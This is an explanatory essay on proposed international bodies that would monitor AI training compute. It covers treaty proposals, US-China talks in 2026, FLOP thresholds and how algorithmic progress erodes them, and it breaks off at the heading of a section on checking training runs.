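# Single-purpose international bodies for monitoring AI training compute, and whether their mandates last

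## What a single-purpose compute monitor is and who has proposed one

A single-purpose compute monitor is a proposed international body whose only task would be to verify facts about large AI training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Depending on the proposal, it would check that states declare every run above an agreed size, or that nobody carries out a run above that size. No such body exists as of December 2026. The closest existing equivalents are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants. People who write about AI treaties borrow from both.

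A body with a single task is politically attractive because two governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is, or about who ought to lead in it, might still agree to let a third party monitor training compute. It is less clear whether member governments would let the body keep to that task, and whether the task would still be worth doing after some years of progress in AI.

### What the monitor would count

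A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to an input. The weights are learned during a training run rather than written by programmers. The model processes a huge body of text, images or other data, while a program repeatedly measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards the loss of human control over advanced AI as the main danger.

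Each step takes arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total number in a training run is its training compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, ten thousand times as much. An H100, the Nvidia chip that much of this literature uses as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak speed. A single H100 would take more than 600 years to train GPT-4. Ten thousand running at 40% of peak speed would take about two months. The chips must also exchange intermediate results while they work, so operators put them side by side in data centres with fast links, cooling and a large supply of electricity.

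Belfield wrote in September 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030. It would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. In *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (Mint, October 2026), members of an interdisciplinary research group estimate that training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years.

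*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, repeats the common argument that compute suits regulation because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centres and their power sources are visible from outside, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and training compute can be measured in FLOP. Excludability depends on a narrow supply chain. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on a single German firm for its mirrors. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each dual-use good under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three.

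Compute is a proxy for what worries governments, which is what a model can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Belfield grants that rules tied directly to capabilities would address these concerns more directly. But developers often learn what a system can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen it. The size of a training run is known beforehand, and it tends to go with capability. Researchers have observed that models trained with more compute and more data perform better in a fairly regular way, a pattern they call scaling laws. This is the reasoning behind a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer must declare a run, accept monitoring of it or not carry it out at all. Scholefield and colleagues, following earlier work by Heim and Koessler, describe the threshold as an "initial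 filter" that picks out the models that deserve a closer look.

Compute is an imperfect filter. Scaling laws describe past data and may not continue to hold. Experts disagree about which compute to count, because developers now also use it to refine a model after its main training and to run the model each time someone uses it. Algorithms improve, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Scholefield and colleagues report that most other measures, such as the number of weights, the quality of the data or the design of the model, are harder to quantify or to observe from outside. Belfield writes that the case for all of his compute-based institutions would weaken considerably if scaling laws failed, or if algorithms or distributed training advanced far enough.

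### Staying on task and staying useful

A body's mandate is what its founding text and its governing members authorise it to do. Mandate widening is a lasting addition to what the body does, whether the members amend the text or let a new practice become established. The members of a compute monitor would widen its mandate if they told it to test models for dangerous skills or to distribute computing power to poorer countries. A change of threshold or method within the same task is an adjustment. For example, the members might lower the monitor's threshold because better algorithms had let smaller training runs produce more capable models, or replace one way of reading chip records with another.

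Some changes fall between adjusting a threshold and widening a mandate. Scholefield and colleagues would let the people who set the threshold add measures other than compute to it. If they added an estimate of a model's capabilities, only the threshold would formally change, but staff who used to count operations would now be judging models. That kind of change counts as widening the mandate, whatever its legal form.

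Mandate durability is how long a body keeps doing its original task without taking on others or losing the ability to do it. A monitor that takes on new tasks could fail because each one may give some member a reason to withhold access or money. A state that has agreed to declare its training runs, for example, has not agreed to let foreigners evaluate its models. A monitor could also fail by keeping to its original task after that task becomes obsolete. Its staff might go on checking large runs, correctly and on time, long after small runs have begun to produce the systems that worry governments. The mandate would be durable by this definition but of little use. The obvious way to deal with an obsolete task is to add new ones, so a monitor's designers cannot guard against one failure without some exposure to the other.

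### How many tasks the proposals give the body

The simplest version appears in an analysis of a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, published in August 2026 by War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy. Each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than a specified amount of compute on covered chips, which are the AI chips that the agreement would require states to declare and open to checking. Runs above this threshold could go ahead only if they were declared and monitored, but the agreement would not cap how large a model either country could train.

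The proposed system is correspondingly small. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that show whether they have been altered. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records and check them against chip inventories. If it found a discrepancy, it would request managed access, which is an inspection under rules that let the host protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

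Each party gets warning from this agreement. War on the Rocks considers that a weaker bargain than a limit on capability, but an easier one to reach. According to the magazine, it makes sense only if both governments expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and a panicked effort to catch up after a rival's surprise would do more harm than secrecy is worth. If a large enough lead in AI were decisive, the leading country would only give away its advantage by declaring its training runs. The magazine presents the agreement as a reference case for studying verification, not as a design to implement directly. A working version would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips and cloud services. The agreement is the clearest example of a single-purpose monitor, but nobody in government has taken it up.

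The much broader treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend could also include a narrow body. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would set the threshold, examine the models and decide whether a risk was unacceptable. If it was, the state concerned would have to pause development. National institutes would therefore do most of the treaty's work, but Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could help with inspections, because neutral inspectors might reduce suspicion between states. If the parties created one and confined its inspectors to chips and data centres, it would be close to a compute monitor, and the national institutes would make all the judgements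 about models. The proposal leaves open whether to create such an institution and how narrow its remit would be.

Even a mandate this limited is unusual among the proposals reviewed in the same paper. Miotti and Wasil call their 2023 proposal a treaty for a global compute cap, which sounds like one task, but the organisation it would create would handle monitoring, enforcement and research. Bilge's draft treaty combines a commission with a joint laboratory for building models that nobody else may build. Cass-Beggs and co-authors propose a framework convention, a general treaty that states fill in later with specific protocols, and list nine possible protocols.

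Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would have three tasks, taken from the IAEA: developing safety standards for the most advanced AI, monitoring and inspecting compliance with them, and promoting research, access and the sharing of benefits. He calls this a dual mandate because the agency would have to spread the technology as well as keep it safe. He also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. This would give the agency leverage over governments that it would lack if it only monitored them, because developers need new generations of chips every few years and cannot rely on a stockpile.

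The extra tasks follow the IAEA's example, and they also give countries with no large training runs of their own a reason to join: access to chips and a share in the benefits. Reciprocal warning is useful to two rivals at the front of the field, but much less useful to a country that would only be asked to open its data centres. Scholefield and colleagues likewise consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives. Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, given the general antagonism, Chinese objections to chip export controls and fears of espionage. The War on the Rocks proposal instead starts with only the two rivals.

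Belfield also expects his proposed agency to grow, and sees this as an advantage. The IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the agency settled its model agreement on inspections about thirteen years after its founding. He writes that an AI agency's responsibilities could likewise grow in small steps, from comparing companies' published policies to monitoring chips remotely and eventually inspecting data centres. The same history suggests that a monitor set up with a fixed and narrow mandate may not keep it.

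The MIRI draft of Scher and colleagues is the most demanding of these plans, and it contains the most direct argument against having only one task. It aims to stop the development of superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training above one threshold and require approval and monitoring above a lower one. Beyond these ordinary compute limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. It would also restrict research into better training methods and enforce export controls against outsiders. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance, under a council whose first members would include the United States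 and China.

Each addition is meant to block a way around the training limit. Someone could train in secret on uncounted chips, so the coalition must find the chips. Better algorithms could produce a dangerous model within the limit, so the coalition must also restrict research on them. Scher and colleagues estimate from past trends that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, they argue, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough, and watching data centres would accomplish nothing. They say they dislike restricting research.

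The MIRI argument is stronger against a single-purpose cap than against a single-purpose register of declared runs. A body that must prevent superintelligence indefinitely probably needs several of these powers, because one successful evasion defeats it. Some evasion is tolerable if the monitor only has to warn two governments of each other's largest projects, at least while the most capable models still come from the largest runs.

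The *Mint* article proposes a different way to use the same chip supply chain. Its "hardwired pause" would halt production of chips that can train new frontier models and permit chips that can only run approved ones. Once the older chips had gone out of use, few large training runs would be left to monitor. This proposal too relies mainly on one control, but the control is on chip production, so any body that operated it would regulate factories rather than monitor compute.

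The calls for an international body that attracted more attention in 2026 were broader or had a different purpose. In May OpenAI expressed support for an organisation led by the United States with China as a member. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report, its work would include safety benchmarks, sharing information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinating policy on high-risk uses. The article does not mention checking training runs. In October Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argued that middle powers should make access to their markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders had by then endorsed a call for an international AI agency.

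Trager (2026), an Oxford researcher on AI governance, made the most developed of these suggestions in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI, and proposes a standards body instead. It would write safety standards for states to put into their own law, certify the countries that meet them and name those that do not. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. The body would not send inspectors to companies. Trager points out that it could check whether a government requires companies to report AI incidents by reading that government's laws. For other checks, it could use data from compute providers and information that developers agree to share. His plan therefore includes some compute monitoring, as one source of evidence among others.

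Trager's chief model is the Financial Action Task Force, which judges how well countries combat money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, and it has grown from 16 members to 40, with some 200 jurisdictions committed to its standards. Trager admires how quickly it adopted rules on terrorist financing, within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those rules also widened its mandate beyond money laundering. A standards body is perhaps bound to widen its mandate, because its usefulness lies in writing new rules as new dangers appear.

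| Proposal | Work of the international body | Single-purpose compute monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| War on the Rocks | Check that large runs are declared and monitored | Yes, as a reference case |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Possibly inspections; national institutes do the rest | Possibly the inspectorate; not the treaty |
| Belfield | Standards, monitoring, benefit-sharing; compliance findings that govern chip exports | No |
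| Scher and colleagues | Training limits, chip tracking, research restrictions | No |
| OpenAI, as reported by The Express Tribune | Benchmarks, information-sharing, policy coordination | No |
| Trager | Standards, certification of states | No |

### Where governments stand

*AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. An agreement between the two would cover most large training runs, while one that left out either country would have a large gap. Their talks are therefore the best available indication of how close a compute monitor is to being created.

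US-China talks on AI began badly at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in going further, but its attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals with its ability to break into computer systems.

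At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The fact sheet gave no starting date for the channel and, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted, did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) observes that the leaders finished their meeting without a formal AI agreement.

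None of this involves verification, in which others check that a state's declaration is correct and complete. Under the September arrangement, neither country has to declare a training run, and neither may check what the other tells it. An incident channel also works after the event, whereas a compute monitor would give notice before a model exists. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. A register of training runs would also require company reporting, an agreed threshold and technical staff. If the channel comes into operation, it will provide some evidence of whether the two bureaucracies can manage even voluntary notification.

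The November follow-up added little in writing. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the subject for the United States, said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for better coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent afterwards announced a more specific understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but VOA found that no written statement from the meeting included it.

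The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips that same week, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. A compute monitor would need to know where chips are. Chinese officials who already see American proposals as traps would have reason to suspect that an inventory of covered chips might also be used to enforce export controls.

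Two days before the September summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) reports this alongside Xi's call for joint management of the technology. After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The first remark rules out a cap for now, and the second makes even a mutual register of training runs difficult. Trump has not been entirely consistent, since in November he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he gave no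 sign of accepting international checks, and during the same trip he again rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI.

The United Nations offers no way around this. In its Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states committed to an international scientific panel on AI. Such a panel can help governments agree on what the risks are, and several of the proposals treat that agreement as a precondition for a treaty. But the panel's job is to assess research, not to check data centres. The next large diplomatic meeting, apart from the two powers' own, is an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to prepare common red lines for it.

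Trump said he refused to open up because the United States leads by at least a year, perhaps two, and a country in the lead does not share. By War on the Rocks' analysis of the bargain it describes, such a refusal is rational if the lead is decisive and will last. Whether it will last is disputed. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and considers the modest results of September near the most that present relations allow. A government that trusts the shorter estimates might want reciprocal warning quite soon, though it would have little use for it if it trusted the longer ones.

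## The compute threshold and why it cannot stay fixed

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model before the run begins, from the model's size and the amount of data. The size is the number of parameters, N, which for practical purposes means the weights. The data is the number of training tokens, D, the words and pieces of words that the model processes in training. The usual estimate is

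C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOP. The 6 comes from counting operations. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to change the weights afterwards costs about twice as much, which adds four more operations per parameter.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed would finish in about 18 days.

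The formula needs counting rules. In a mixture-of-experts model such as China's DeepSeek-V3, each token passes through only part of the network, so N should include only the parameters that the token uses. Chips can also save time by working with less precise numbers, and a developer might argue that these cruder operations should count for less. Scher and colleagues rule this out in their draft treaty by counting the operations both as 16-bit equivalents and in the format the developer used, then taking the higher figure.

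### Where laws and proposals draw the line

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training, which is any further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. For runs above 10²² FLOP, a state would have to report the run before it started, open the code and data to the technical body's staff, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside monitored facilities, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

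These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example would be illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a number below the state of the art because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous and they wanted a margin for better algorithms.

Existing law is much more permissive, and none of the rules below forbids a training run because of its size. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three official regimes, of which only the EU AI Act is binding law in force. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on the developer. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the Trump administration revoked it. Britain has a voluntary code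 with comparable benchmarks. California's 2025 frontier AI law, which is not part of Ansari's comparison, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

Other treaty proposals fall in between or well above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists a ban at 10²⁵ from Al Ramiah and colleagues, and bans at 10²⁷ from Miotti and colleagues and from Anthony Aguirre, who would also require a licence above 10²⁵. The last two proposals also limit the speed of a cluster, to roughly the capacity of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s respectively.

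| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Report, approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²³ | Ban on post-training | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban on any training run | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Ban | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, extra duties | In force |
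| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁵ | Licence | Proposals |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report to the government | Revoked |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Ban | Proposals |

*Trends in AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the largest known data centre in November 2026 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, a site that size could perform 10²⁴ operations in under half an hour and 10²⁶ in about two days.

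### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

If better algorithms and training data halve the compute needed for a given capability every h months, a capability that needs C₀ today will need, after t months,

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose h is 8. After 24 months, the compute needed to reach a given capability has halved three times, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall to 1.25 × 10²³ to catch the same capability. If the limit stayed at 10²⁴, a developer could legally train a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier.

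Eight months is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024 Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute required for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The newest estimate is similar. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four measurements into a rate that corresponds to a halving time of about nine months. Most other recent estimates are faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho reviewed the literature and gave a best guess that required compute falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The same review gives sixfold a year as the main estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. The highest figure,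 sixtyfold a year, comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, December 2025), although Scher's overall guess is nearer twentyfold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | h, in months | A 10²⁴ limit after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5× | 9 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 2.7× | 8.4 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 4.6 | 2.8 × 10²² |
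| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.6 | 1 × 10²² |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20× | 2.8 | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60× | 2 | 3 × 10²⁰ |

The results in the last column differ by a factor of more than 500. If Ho's best guess is right, the threshold for the ban would have to fall to 10²² within two years, which is the level at which Scher and colleagues now propose to start asking for reports.

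The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Tadepalli gives half the weight in an average to the falling cost of running models, because the aim is to estimate how much research AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips. Scher looked for the smallest training run that had reached each level of capability by a given date. This is closest to the monitor's problem, because a limit meant to keep unmonitored developers from reaching a known capability depends on the least compute needed to reach it. In the LessWrong discussion of Scher's post, a critic who thought sixtyfold was too high still thought threefold was too low for reaching a capability that already exists.

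The data are also sparse. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI observes that this pair, taken literally, implies that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹² a year, or more than 200 million. The slower estimates also have problems, since most assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

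It is also uncertain whether the old rate would continue under a treaty. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 to the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and to a better balance between model size and data. Both changes save more compute in larger runs. Tadepalli calculates that the gains in their work that do not depend on scale total only about 2.6-fold over eleven years. If that is right, a cap that stopped runs from growing would also slow algorithmic progress below the cap. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the results at 10²³ are extrapolations. The experiments also did not test improvements in data, which Ho thinks may account for much of the progress.

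A cap would probably not stop researchers from finding new methods either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have come about even if nobody could use more than eight H100s. The drift might also speed up as AI takes over more of the research. In Tadepalli's simulations, this produced accelerating progress with no additional chips or people in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli stresses that this share is not a forecast, but it is a reason not to treat h as a constant.

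All this assumes that the aim is to catch a fixed capability. A register of declared runs, like the one in the War on the Rocks proposal, instead aims to warn each government of the other's largest projects. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the price of a given amount of chip performance has fallen by about a third a year since 2023. More and more ordinary runs will therefore cross any fixed threshold. To stay equally close to the frontier, a register's threshold that began at 10²⁶ would have to rise to 2.5 × 10²⁷ in two years. Members of a cap would lower their threshold over time, while members of a register would raise theirs. Both changes are adjustments, because the monitor would still check the size of training runs.

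Lowering the threshold soon makes compliance harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but 100 fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. At 40% of peak speed, those 100 chips would perform 1.25 × 10²³ operations in about five weeks. Even if the compute needed for the same result halves only every eight months, that would be enough in two years to match a run that a 10²⁴ limit ought to catch today.

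### Compute that a pre-training count leaves out

The formula C ≈ 6ND describes pre-training compute. Developers now also spend compute in several other ways to make models more capable, and a monitor's members would want to cover some of them. This would widen the mandate if the staff had to judge data or methods, or watch how people use finished models, but it would only be an adjustment if they were still establishing how much compute went into a training run.

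Much recent AI progress comes from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts many tasks and a program adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to good results. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A count of pre-training compute alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 as the more capable model.

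Including this compute would be an adjustment to the threshold. Scher and colleagues already include it by defining a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its total. The members would need a new counting rule, because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate trial answers, which the 6ND formula does not cover. They would also need a lower limit for changes to existing models. Many developers have published their models' weights, so a treaty could not recall those models, but it could still forbid large changes to them. Scher and colleagues go further and have inspectors check that training code uses only approved techniques. This would widen a single-purpose monitor's mandate, because inspectors would be judging research methods.

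**Inference** means running a finished model. A model often gives better answers if it can reason for longer or make many attempts, so its user can increase its capability after training has ended. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass would take perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes heavy use of inference. The three official regimes in that comparison do not cover inference.

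*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests keeping a 10²⁶ threshold for pre-training and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would still be an adjustment to the threshold if inspectors could apply the lower one by counting something, such as the amount of reinforcement learning, but they would be judging the model if they had to decide what its post-training was for.

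Metering inference would clearly widen the monitor's mandate. The monitor would be watching services that people use every day, and Ansari points out that checking individual queries intrudes on privacy in a way that checking training runs does not. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of one unit of training compute to four of inference, so there would also be more to watch. Metering also might not work. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing inference and finds none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, which is the party an international monitor would need to check.

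The need for it may be smaller than these figures suggest. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) argues that if dangerous capabilities take a great deal of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and the monitor would already know about those. Ord (2025) also noted that many techniques plateau, after which more inference does not help. But neither argument applies to a model that is dangerous on a handful of chips.

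In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. The usual count includes only the smaller model's own training. Members could adjust it to include the compute the teacher spent writing the training data, roughly 2N operations per token for a teacher with N parameters. But much of the saving comes from the teacher's original training, which another company may have paid for years earlier. To deal with that, the monitor would have to trace the origin of training data or control who can buy answers from strong models, and either would widen its mandate. Members could instead leave distillation uncounted and lower the threshold faster, which would catch more harmless runs but keep the monitor's task the same.

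**Runs across several sites.** Large training runs used to need a single site because their chips had to be joined by fast links. As methods for distributed training improve, a developer can divide a run among clusters that are each too small to attract attention, and MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research warns that monitoring only the largest data centres encourages this. A limit on total compute already applies to such a run. Adding up records from several sites, requiring states to declare smaller clusters, or limiting the memory of undeclared ones would each be an adjustment. Barnett also considers asking internet providers to look for the traffic that a distributed run produces. If the monitor did this, its mandate would widen, because it would be inspecting communications that mostly have nothing to do with AI. Governments could instead leave the search to their own intelligence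 agencies, without changing the monitor's mandate.

### Who may change the number

If the threshold is in the text of the treaty, changing it takes an amendment, which every government may have to ratify. This protects states against unwelcome surprises, but it is slow. If an amendment took two years, the threshold would by then be eight times too high at a halving time of eight months, and a hundred times too high on Ho's best guess.

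A vote of the members is faster, but how much faster depends on how many of them can block it. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the technical body proposes changes to the thresholds, and either the United States or China can veto them. A government with an advantage in algorithms gains from a threshold that is too high, and it could keep the old one by doing nothing.

The draft therefore gives the Director-General, who heads the technical body, a limited power to act alone. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the thresholds at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council of member governments approves it. This power is more useful for responding to a sudden advance than to gradual progress, which hardly requires it. At a halving time of eight months, gradual progress lowers the right threshold by only about 8% in thirty days.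 Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

The default outcome when nobody decides matters as much as who decides. Under this draft, the old threshold returns after thirty days. In an earlier version on the website If Anyone Builds It, a developer could go ahead with a medium-sized run if the agency did not reply to the report within thirty days, unless the agency had asked for more time. The later draft replaced this with written approval from inspectors of both powers. For thresholds, the equivalent change would let the Director-General's emergency number stand unless the council rejected it.

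The treaty could also schedule reductions in the threshold, such as halving it every eight months unless the members vote otherwise. Estimates of h range from two to nine months, so any schedule would soon be wrong, but governments that wanted a higher threshold would have to win a vote. Another option is to leave a wide margin from the start. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that efficiency gains mean the amount of monitored compute must either grow or start large.

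Whoever has the power to change the threshold, politics limits how far they can move it. A cut from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP is legally an adjustment, but it would extend the rules from a few large companies to anyone who can run sixteen H100s for a week, including many universities. Governments that accepted inspections of the largest laboratories may object to this as strongly as they would to giving the body a new task. They therefore have a reason to agree in advance on how far the threshold may move without their consent.

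### The dispute over compute as a proxy

The case for counting compute is strongest at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that advances there have come mainly from larger training runs. Over the period studied, frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Training is also the easiest stage to watch because, according to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a single cluster of a few chips to run.

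One of the best arguments against thresholds comes from the same research, which found that the compute different developers need for the same capability varies by up to 61 times, so two runs of equal size can produce very different models. Ansari writes that it is now "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability, and draws on Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and risk was never stable. If a skilled laboratory needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a capability that takes a weaker one 6 × 10²⁵, a single limit is either too loose for the first or needlessly strict for the second.

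Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these facts and reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Pistillo and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, want it combined with capability tests and monitoring after release, and Ansari agrees that thresholds remain useful for screening. This is a good defence of a threshold in national law, where a regulator can then test the model. It is a much weaker defence for a single-purpose monitor, which cannot test models without widening its mandate. Another body has to do the testing, as national AI safety institutes would under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend.

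Scher and colleagues reply differently. Like Belfield, they use compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before its training. They also want to prevent dangerous models from existing at all, so their threshold has to stop a dangerous run before there is a finished model to test. To make this more likely, the draft sets a low threshold, restricts research and provides for evaluations of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would help the technical body adjust the thresholds. The cap therefore depends on powers that a single-purpose monitor would not have.

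A register depends less on the accuracy of compute as a proxy, because it can tolerate occasionally missing an unusually efficient run. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where developers reproduce existing capabilities at much lower cost. Compute is therefore most informative for a threshold set close to the largest runs, and least informative in the lower range into which a cap has to move year after year.

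## How large training runs could be checked

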